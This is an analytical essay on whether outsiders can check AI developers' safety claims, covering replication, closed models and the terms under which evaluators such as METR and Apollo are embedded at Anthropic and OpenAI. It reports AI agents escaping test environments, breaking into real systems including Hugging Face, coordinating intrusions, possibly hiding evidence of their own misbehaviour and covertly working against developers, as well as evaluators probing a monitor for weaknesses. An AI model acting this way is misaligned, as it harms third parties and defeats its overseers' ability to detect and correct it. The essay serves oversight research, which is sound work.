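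Suppose an unsafe chatbot has a 1 per cent chance of passing the vendor's test. If the chatbot fails, there is a 10 per cent chance that the vendor reports a pass anyway, because of a software bug, a marking error or dishonesty. If the vendor always reports a pass for a safe chatbot, the likelihood ratio for a reported pass is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.11. A reported pass then lowers the chance that the chatbot is unsafe from 20 per cent to 2.7 per cent. If the vendor never misreported, it would lower that chance to 0.25 per cent.

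If the same bug recurs every time the vendor repeats its test, repetition will never lower the chance that the safety result is wrong below about 2.4 per cent. A single test by a second team that is no more reliable, but writes its own questions and makes mistakes independently of the vendor, would lower it to 0.3 per cent.

### When two laboratories disagree

The sociologist Harry Collins explained why a failed replication may not settle whether the original result was right. In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars in his laboratory had detected gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing, but Weber could reply that their detectors were worse than his. To know which detectors were good, the physicists had to know whether there were waves to detect, which was the question they were using the detectors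 to answer. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

Physicists eventually stopped believing Weber, though Collins thought the evidence alone could not have forced them to. The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that they had good reasons, including a calibration test. Critics fed artificial pulses into the detectors, and their method of analysis found the pulses more reliably than Weber's did. Weber objected that real waves might not look like the pulses. AI evaluators who plant faults in a model to check their auditors face the same objection, since real faults might not look like the planted ones.

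The regress is more serious for some AI results than for others. When two teams got very different results from GPT-4 Turbo on the same software flaws, anyone could tell which team had drawn out more of its ability, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Results are harder to judge when no one finds a problem. If two teams attack the hospital's chatbot and neither gets a dangerous answer, the chatbot may be safe or both attacks may have been weak. The most convincing evidence of a strong attack would be a dangerous answer, which neither team has.

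A developer can also use the regress to dismiss an unwelcome finding, by saying that the outsiders used the wrong settings. If the right settings are secret, nobody outside can check that claim.

### Four things an outsider might repeat

The most thorough replication would be to retrain the model with the same data and method. If ten models trained this way all behaved well, the good behaviour would probably not be an accident of one training run. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model unless the developer releases its data and training code. Even then, few could afford to. Private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026).

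Rerunning the developer's test is much cheaper. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, classes this as a "confirmatory" assessment, which checks whether the developer's own assessment supports its conclusions. An outsider would need the same questions, scoring rules, surrounding software and version of the model. But an ordinary customer can use only the released product, and the developer may have tested an earlier version with reduced safeguards.

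Published descriptions of tests also leave out useful details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on tests for chemical and biological misuse of OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the others lacked. Some secrecy is reasonable, because published questions might end up in a later model's training data, and questions about weapons could be dangerous to publish.

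Outsiders can reanalyse the data without access to the model, provided the developer shares its transcripts. If the vendor released the chatbot's 520 test answers, other pharmacists could mark them again. Re-marking would reveal a lenient marker, but not a badly chosen set of questions. Similarly, Anthropic could have let readers count Claude 2's bad responses without releasing the model's weights.

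Outsiders can also test the same claim in another way, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a "robustness" assessment. Even if the model is closed, they can do this for anything the public product does. A new method is more likely than a rerun to reveal a flaw in the original design, such as gaps in a list of dangerous combinations. But if the results differ, the vendor can blame the new method, and the regress starts again.

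### What researchers can infer from a closed model

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines three problems with studying a model only through its developer's service. The paper is for scientists who use language models in research, but safety evaluators face the same problems.

A test result is useful later only if the model's name still refers to the same model, but developers update models without announcing it. They also withdraw old models, after which no outsider can repeat the research done on them. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem, and cite a study in which the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60 per cent between March and June 2023.

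Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that this study had tested the models only on prime numbers. GPT-4 had mostly gone from calling every number prime to calling every number composite. Its mathematical ability had probably changed very little, but its answers had changed greatly, and a safety claim about what a chatbot tells pharmacists is about its answers.

A developer could reduce the problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping that version available for a reasonable time, and giving credible assurances that it has not changed. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no developer that did all three.

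The credit assignment problem is that outsiders see only what the whole service does, not which part of it is responsible. Besides the model, a service may include hidden instructions, filters and web search. If the hospital's chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an outsider cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. This matters if the developer claims that the model itself is not inclined to help with such requests.

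The information restriction problem is that a closed model usually provides only text. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor would want to know how confident the model is. Researchers usually estimate its confidence from the probabilities the model gives to different words. Asking the model to state its confidence is not a reliable substitute.

Those probabilities matter for safety tests too, including Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare failures. If a prompt produces a harmful text once in a million attempts, an outsider who sees only the answers would need a million attempts on average to see it.

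Michaelov and colleagues summarise which aims each kind of model can support:

| Aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a possible solution that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate how a model behaves | Only in principle, if researchers can deal with versioning | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if they can also deal with credit assignment | Yes |
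| Explain a model from its behaviour | Only in principle, if they can deal with all three problems | Yes |
| Explain a model from its internal workings | No | Sometimes, but they may need the training data or code |

Unlike the table, parts of the paper also count credit assignment as an obstacle to evaluating a model's behaviour. According to the paper, though, if versioning were solved, researchers could evaluate a closed service as a complete product without knowing why it behaves as it does. That would be enough to support the hospital's claim about the answers pharmacists receive, but not the developer's claims about the model inside the service.

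Taylor (2026) notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that anyone can check a machine-checkable proof from an unreleased model, but that other critical fields lag behind. Taylor runs an AI company, but the point about proofs does not depend on trusting him. A proof contains everything needed to verify it, unlike a developer's statement that its model gave no dangerous answers in 10,000 attempts. Even if every published answer is harmless, readers cannot see whether the developer left any out.

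### Showing harm and showing safety

An outsider needs only one case to show that a closed model can do something harmful. If a researcher gets the hospital's chatbot to endorse a fatal combination of drugs and records the exchange, the researcher has shown that it gave that answer, even if the vendor replaces the chatbot the next morning. Michaelov and colleagues call such findings existence proofs and consider closed products suitable for this kind of research, although a finding may not apply to other versions.

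The outsider cannot use the same method to confirm that the chatbot does *not* endorse dangerous combinations. This limit is partly logical and would also apply to an open-weight model. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) contrasts most AI research, which shows what a system can do, with safety research, which has to show what nobody can make it do.

Keeping the model closed makes this worse because it may not be possible to combine results from different teams. Suppose ten teams each put 30,000 independent, randomly chosen questions from pharmacists to a chatbot and get no dangerous answers. If they all tested the same fixed weights and software, their 300,000 answers together are enough to support the claim that fewer than 1 answer in 100,000 is dangerous. If the vendor may have changed the chatbot between the tests, each team's results apply only to the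 version it tested, and support only a claim of fewer than about 1 in 10,000.

The hospital claims only that dangerous answers are rare, so a single dangerous answer does not refute the claim. A researcher who finds one after trying thousands of prompts designed to elicit it has not shown that pharmacists will see such answers too often. To refute the claim, outsiders need a representative sample of pharmacists' questions, and usually only the hospital and its vendor have one.

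Harmful cases can be hard to repeat as well. A vendor that learns of a fault may fix it the same day, which is good for patients but means nobody can reproduce the finding. Michaelov and colleagues recommend reporting the approximate version and the date of each test. Outsiders should also keep the full exchange, because a single quoted sentence won't convince a sceptic once the fault has been fixed.

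Outsiders have even less evidence when a developer has not released the model. Thorsten Holz, a computer security researcher, raised this problem in *Who checks what AI can do?*, an editorial in *Science* in August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for disclosing this, but writes that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, likewise argue that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents.

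Holz's claim is slightly too strong for the attack on Hugging Face, because victims can sometimes detect harm by themselves. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. But Hugging Face could not rerun OpenAI's test to find out why the models had attacked, and outsiders could not examine escapes that never reached anyone else.

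### How often anybody checks

Navaie tried to measure how often safety researchers cite independent checks of their work. In a pilot published in July 2026, he read ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Four were about training with human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about the inner workings of models and one about robustness. He found no citation of an independent replication, outside audit or outside red-team study of any paper's main claim.

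With a sample this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field. He coded all the papers himself, so nobody can tell whether another reader would have coded them the same way, and the interval does not account for coding mistakes. A study of at least 30 papers with two coders is under way.

The measure itself may be a bigger problem. A paper that announces a new result can rarely cite a replication of it, because nobody else has had time to do one, so even papers in a healthy field might score close to zero. To find out how often researchers check each other's work, someone would have to look for later attempts to replicate papers that are a few years old. The pilot also covered research papers, not developers' reports on their products, so it provides only indirect evidence about safety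 claims for commercial models.

Navaie found that nine of the same ten papers discussed their limitations in some substance, but none cited anyone who had checked their claims. He proposes that researchers commission at least one independent and hostile replication of any major safety claim. Where they have to withhold something, they should list it, justify withholding it, explain how others can get access, and say when they will reconsider.

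### Good science that nobody can repeat

Replication cannot be the only way to establish a result, because some sciences study events that happen once. In 1987, light and neutrinos from an exploding star reached the Earth. Astronomers cannot repeat the explosion, but they accept that the neutrinos arrived because detectors in three countries recorded them. Other results depend on a unique instrument. Only the Large Hadron Collider could produce enough Higgs bosons to confirm the discovery announced in 2012, but two separate teams found the particle using different detectors.

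The philosophers Sabina Leonelli and Stephan Guttinger argue that replication is not a universal standard for good research. Leonelli points out that scientists' control over what they study varies greatly. Someone who runs a computer program can expect the same output each time, but a biologist who studies wild animals cannot. The biologist instead needs detailed records of the circumstances, and other skilled observers to compare notes with. Guttinger adds that anyone who holds this view must explain which kinds of research are exempt, since otherwise any researcher whose result fails to replicate could claim an exemption.

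A lack of replication is harder to justify for developers of closed models than for astronomers, who cannot repeat a supernova, because the developers could let outsiders repeat many of their tests and have decided not to. A closer comparison is the Large Hadron Collider, where separate teams with their own detectors made up for the lack of a second collider. Outside evaluators working inside a developer might similarly make up for the lack of outside replication, if they are independent enough.

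### Secret data and drug regulators

Developers have a stronger defence in the comparison with medicine, where drug companies run most of the trials of their own products and keep much of the data confidential, yet doctors still prescribe the drugs. But as Freedman and Hadfield point out, a drug company does not decide whether its own results are good enough. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can examine and reanalyse individual patients' records, inspect trial sites and refuse to approve the drug. Hatheway notes that nothing equivalent exists for AI.

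The painkiller Vioxx shows both the value and the limits of this system. A 2000 journal article on a trial of the drug left out 3 of the 20 heart attacks among patients who took it. The manufacturer had reported all 20 to the FDA, so the regulator had better information than the article's readers. Even so, Vioxx stayed on sale until 2004, when another trial confirmed the danger and the manufacturer withdrew it.

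Drug approval therefore shows that the public can have good reason to trust a result it can't repeat, as long as someone independent can see the data and act on them. It doesn't support trust in a company's summary alone. Drugs are also more open to outside testing than the comparison suggests, since any chemist can analyse a pill and any university can run a new trial of it.

### What open weights would and would not solve

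Releasing the weights would solve the versioning problem for anyone who kept a copy and let outsiders run the model without the developer's filters. Michaelov and colleagues warn that open weights would not guarantee sound conclusions. Open weights do not reveal the training data, so researchers might not know whether it included the test questions. Having the weights also doesn't ensure that a test measures the right thing.

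Sharing code has similar limits. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) reviews 640 papers, many of which still lacked the materials or instructions needed to repeat the work. Some conferences award badges to authors who share their materials. The review found that a badge often meant the materials existed, but did not reliably mean that they would run properly or that others could still reproduce the results years later.

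If a safety claim depends on filters and the model's tendency to refuse, releasing the weights so that outsiders can check the claim could make it false, even if it was true before. Anyone could then remove the filters and train the model not to refuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential, and proposes giving outside auditors secure access to them.

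Engineers can also arrange a test in which neither side sees the other's secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August pilot in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused questions from a standard safety test. The encrypted questions and model weights went into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose hardware can prove which code it is running. Both sides had approved the code beforehand, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

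AVERI did not publish a safety score from the pilot, so the pilot is evidence that the method works, not that the model is safe. If Google kept the same weights, another team could later repeat the test on them. A team using the ordinary service could not be sure it was testing the same weights. A hospital that relied on the result would also need proof that the chatbot its pharmacists use runs on the weights tested in the enclave.

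## Can outside assessors replace independent replication?

The hospital cannot repeat most of the developer's tests or see the records behind them, so to believe the results it has to trust either the developer or an outsider to whom the developer has given access. Scientists also trust each other's reports more often than the ideal of replication suggests, and philosophers have tried to work out when this is reasonable.

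### When to take someone's word

In 1985, the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them had the time and skills to check the whole experiment, so each believed the result partly because of what the others told them. Hardwig concluded that people can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence themselves, as long as they have good reasons to think someone else has it. He later added that such trust depends on the other person's character as well as their knowledge. A good witness is honest, competent and careful, and knows the limits of their own competence.

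Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a beginner can choose between experts who disagree. The beginner can look at how well each expert answers the other's arguments, whether further experts agree, what credentials and interests each has, and how often each has been right before. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse takes place. Goldman warned that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert would repeat whatever the first said, so agreement counts only if the experts formed their opinions at least partly independently.

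These ideas suggest four conditions for an outside assessor of an AI model. The assessor must be competent enough to recognise a fault, have access to the places where it would show, be independent enough not to overlook it, and be free to report it. The public hears about the fault only if all four conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each condition has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the others do, an unsafe model's fault is reported with probability 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, and the model gets a clean report the other 34 per cent of the time. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe before the assessment, and a safe model always gets a clean report. A clean report then lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to about 8 per cent.

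If the assessor has only a 50 per cent chance of seeing the right records, an unsafe model gets a clean report 64 per cent of the time, and a clean report lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to only 14 per cent. Even an assessor who was perfect in every other respect would miss the fault half the time.

### Publishing only the best of five studies

A developer that controls what its assessors publish can choose among their results, just as a vendor can publish only the best of its own tests. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, and that a safe model always passes a study while an unsafe one passes 30 per cent of the time. If the developer announces one study and publishes a clean result, the likelihood ratio is 0.3, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls to 7 per cent. If it commissions five independent studies and publishes only the best, an unsafe model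 gets a clean report with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83, so a clean report lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only to 17 per cent.

If the developer published all five studies and all were clean, the ratio would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.002, and the chance would fall below 0.1 per cent. A reader who sees one clean report needs to know how many others the developer commissioned.

A veto over a single study does limited damage. If readers know that there was only one study, and the assessor wrote the report freely, a published clean report still has a ratio of 0.3, because a veto can suppress a bad report but not change its findings. Failure to publish also suggests a bad report, since a developer would normally publish a clean one. A veto is much more harmful when nobody outside knows which studies began. Medical journals faced this problem with drug trials, and since 2005 the leading ones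 have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients. A public register of AI assessments could likewise show which studies began.

### The terms on which METR has worked

METR, a nonprofit, has assessed models from most of the leading developers. It does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it free access to their models. According to METR's *Updates*, as of August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it probably does not depend on the developers' money. However, it needs their permission to assess unreleased models, because nobody else can provide access to them.

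In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while reasoning), and confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the final report but could remove confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions. Before approving the release of its information, any company could also leave without anyone being told.

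Silent exits could make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose that 20 per cent of companies have a serious problem, half of these leave, and every other company stays. Only 11 per cent of the remaining companies then have the problem, so a reader who takes them as typical will underestimate how common it is. There is no evidence that any company left, but under these terms readers could not have found out if one had.

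METR also admits that needing good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that was not very relevant to its assessment. Careful researchers already drop claims they cannot defend. These omissions would bias the report only if METR held flattering claims to a lower standard, and readers can't check whether it did. Still, METR has told readers where to be suspicious, as Hardwig's good witness would.

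METR called these terms an improvement on earlier arrangements, but the older kind continued. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to a version without the usual safeguards and could read the model's raw reasoning. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, so it had less freedom to report than it had in May.

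METR does publish unfavourable findings. In May, METR (2026) found that the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. By Goldman's standards, this is a reason to take METR's favourable findings more seriously, since an assessor who always agreed with the developer would tell readers nothing new.

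### Three looks at Anthropic's August report

METR's next reviews of Anthropic differed greatly in what the reviewers could see. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after showing Anthropic a draft.

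The reviewers independently assessed Anthropic's reasoning but did not independently check its facts. They could check whether its conclusions followed from the evidence it described, much as a referee does for a scientific journal. If Anthropic had overlooked a set of records, or measured something badly without realising it, reviewers with only its report would probably have missed this too. This is close to Goldman's case of a second expert who depends on the first.

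METR had much more information for a second review, published on 5 November, including extensive non-public data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the published report would have found it much harder to justify that disagreement.

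On the same day, METR published a broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

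Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them on the grounds that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, because evidence of this danger also shows others how to produce it. But publishing the explanation would also hurt Anthropic commercially, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the redaction was for safety.

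The redactions are a particular problem because METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. If an assessor reports that a model's weights match a published fingerprint, readers only have to trust that the assessor compared them. They also have to trust the assessor's judgement when the evidence is ambiguous. Readers would normally test that judgement by hearing another expert challenge it, but outside experts cannot properly do so without seeing the evidence.

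### METR moves in

The work behind both November reports began before Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described the arrangement that resulted from this promise on 15 October. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

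Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined kinds of redactions, and METR can publicly dispute these without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The article compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. This comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank cannot choose its regulator or ask it to leave.

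METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of the August report. Anthropic could therefore let SecureBio publish a favorable review but block an unfavorable one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

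### Six days and too much to read

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees of the nonprofit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, investigated. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. That allowed at most 18 person-days of work, and OpenAI had asked them to examine only one week of the agents' activity.

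The three could not read all the material themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that such agents are much less reliable than human researchers and have much worse judgement. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

This weakens some findings more than others. If an agent finds a message in which one OpenAI model tells another how to break into a server, a person can read the message and confirm it. If the agent misjudged the message, the only harm is the time the person spent checking it. But if the agent reports that it found no messages of some kind, or that most of the models had a certain motive, nobody can confirm this without reading a large share of the records.

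Anthropic ran into the same difficulty in its own investigation. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for cases where its models broke into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the AI agents the company used for this search overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff discovered the omission in August, before METR had looked at the records, because they were assembling material to share with it. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January.

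Anthropic then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Anthropic's model Claude reviewed. A person reading one transcript a minute would need about 77 years of full-time work to read the flagged ones. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as bad.

Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but four is a small sample. By the rule for clean records, a search that misses up to 53 per cent of such incidents could still find all four more than 5 per cent of the time. The same partner also built the tests in which all four happened, so a different kind of incident might be harder to find. An assessor could test the search better by hiding a few hundred invented incidents of many kinds among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

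### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the research labs Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table draws on OpenAI's and the assessors' own descriptions, as reported in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones.

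| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its tests and monitors missed | Versions of the model saved during that run, with records of training, tests and monitoring |
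| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, for up to 24 person-months, compared with about four person-months for the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case. Apollo will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether models do so under demanding tests, whether they have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These questions suit an inside assessor because an ordinary customer cannot examine OpenAI's training records or its internal use of AI.

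Apollo may speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that outside researchers discover their blind spots by interviewing employees. She says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to staff at all, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

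If 1 in 20 employees knows about a problem that isn't in the records, an assessor who interviews ten employees chosen at random has about a 40 per cent chance of meeting at least one who knows. If a manager draws up the list and leaves out everyone who knows, on purpose or because they work in another department, the chance is zero. An employee may also hesitate to contact an assessor who has to tell the company first. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

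Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. OpenAI has a reason for this rule, since employees can be mistaken and others can later hold the company to a formal statement. But the rule also lets OpenAI keep an employee's unwelcome remark out of the report by refusing to attest to it. Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI refused and how this limits its conclusions, but not what the employee said.

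OpenAI can redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind the conclusions, but it can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms leave Apollo fairly free to report its findings, and because it has publicly announced two reports, people would notice if one never appeared. Apollo is less free to investigate, since OpenAI selects the models and the people.

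METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the access that OpenAI has agreed to. Even a careful assessment would therefore not cover a problem that arose in another run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

Goodfire's role is more like a consultant's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. According to a news report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. He reads the refusal as a sign of good motives, but says the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it doesn't count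 as a fourth independent opinion.

Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so he knows the subject well, but OpenAI had recently fired him and two others who worked on safety, so he may also have a grievance. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The lack of a standard explains why the terms differ between assessors, but OpenAI did not need one to give assessors the access Altman had promised.

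### What would be good enough

Two months before OpenAI's announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed a letter on what embedded evaluation requires. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for independence from the developer, several assessors with different expertise, openness about methods and findings, protection from retaliation, and the access a highly privileged employee would have. These conditions match the four derived from Hardwig and Goldman fairly well. The table compares most of them with the two companies' arrangements.

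| Condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the developer | No payment, but Anthropic chose METR and provides its access | OpenAI chose them, and Goodfire mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| Several assessors | One with full access, others with less | Four, each with a separate subject |
| Free to publish | No veto, and METR can dispute redactions | Redactions allowed, and Apollo can explain their effect |
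| Access like a senior employee's | Roughly, with stated exceptions | No, according to critics and a former employee |

Retaliation is harder to judge from the outside. The letter's proposals include protection against lawsuits, as well as funding that would continue after an unflattering report. But a developer can still decline to renew an agreement. Apollo's lasts four months, and everyone involved knows that OpenAI will decide whether to renew it.

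Some of the signatories lead organisations that would carry out these evaluations, so they have an interest in more being done. The head of Transluce signed in a personal capacity, and Transluce then accepted an arrangement that falls short of the letter's condition on access. This is understandable if the alternative was no access, but it suggests that assessors cannot enforce minimum conditions by themselves, because a developer can find another assessor who will accept less.

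In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels instead of a single minimum. The levels run from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. They regarded the lowest level as a starting point for advanced AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

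A reader could use such a scale to judge how much weight to give a report that finds no problems. The six-day investigation at OpenAI probably belongs near the bottom. METR's present arrangement at Anthropic is higher because its staff remain in the company and can follow up what they find, but it is still far from the top. An assessor who uses the company's own search tools on the company's own records has to assume that both are complete, and Anthropic's overlooked transcripts show that even a developer that wants to share everything can miss some records.

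The law so far requires little outside assessment. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for independent outside evaluations of the models with the greatest risks, with some exceptions. The EU's AI Act goes further because under it the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. These experts don't have to worry about whether the developer will invite them back. OpenAI links its new assessments to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement in which it and other companies promised independent assessments of their safety controls.

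### Checking records without trusting their owner

Technical methods could replace trust in some parts of an assessment. The secure enclave that AVERI and Google tried in August can prove that a given test ran on given weights. A simpler tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string that anyone can calculate from a file and that changes if the file is altered. If the hospital's vendor published the hash of its test records on the day of the test, an assessor who received the records a year later could recalculate it to check that nobody had changed them since.

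A hash cannot prove that the vendor recorded everything. It would help if the vendor's computers gave every test run a number and added its hash to a public list before anyone knew the result. Dropping bad runs would then leave gaps, and an assessor could check whether a search had covered the whole list. With such a list, Anthropic might have noticed earlier that its first search had left out a set of transcripts.

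The computers that keep the list would also need protection, including from the models, because even perfect copies of falsified logs would not help an assessor. In October, METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record their activity as security-critical.

None of these methods can establish whether a test would have caught an unsafe model. A hash doesn't reveal whether the questions were searching or trivial, and an enclave will run a badly designed test as reliably as a good one. People still have to make that judgement, and technical checks would mainly let them spend their limited time on it. The checks would also leave readers with fewer claims to accept on trust.

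### Which jobs of replication an assessor can do

Replication catches mistakes, exposes lucky results, makes fraud harder and shows how widely a finding holds. Outside assessors are already useful for catching mistakes. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported that they had spent three weeks trying to get past the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities, which they could not have done without inside access.

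An assessor with access to a fixed model can also find out whether it passed a test by luck, by asking it thousands of new questions. But the assessor could find out whether the training succeeded by luck only if the developer trained the model again, and no current agreement seems to provide for that.

Fraud is harder to hide from an on-site assessor than from a reader of published reports, especially if the assessor can talk to staff privately. A dishonest developer would have to falsify its records consistently and rely on everyone who knew to keep quiet. OpenAI's list of approved staff is therefore a larger weakness than it may seem, because it restricts the conversations most likely to expose a deception.

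An assessor can try new methods and situations, but only while the agreement lasts and within the access it allows. Other scientists can test a published result years later, without the first team's permission and with techniques that did not exist at the time of the original work. They may also be rivals who want to prove the result wrong, and no developer has invited assessors of that kind.

Relying on embedded assessors also leaves nobody to check their work. Physicists stopped believing Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves after several other laboratories built their own detectors and didn't find the waves he had reported. If METR and a second assessor disagreed about evidence that Anthropic had redacted, readers would have to decide between them without seeing that evidence.

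A second assessor would still help if the access were good. In the earlier example, where each condition had a 90 per cent chance of holding, a clean report had a ratio of 0.34. If a second assessor sees the same records but otherwise works independently, two clean reports have a ratio of 0.17. If the shared records have only a 50 per cent chance of containing the fault, the second assessor lowers the ratio only from 0.64 to 0.54. Showing OpenAI's assessors more records could therefore add more to the value of their reports than appointing a fifth assessor would.

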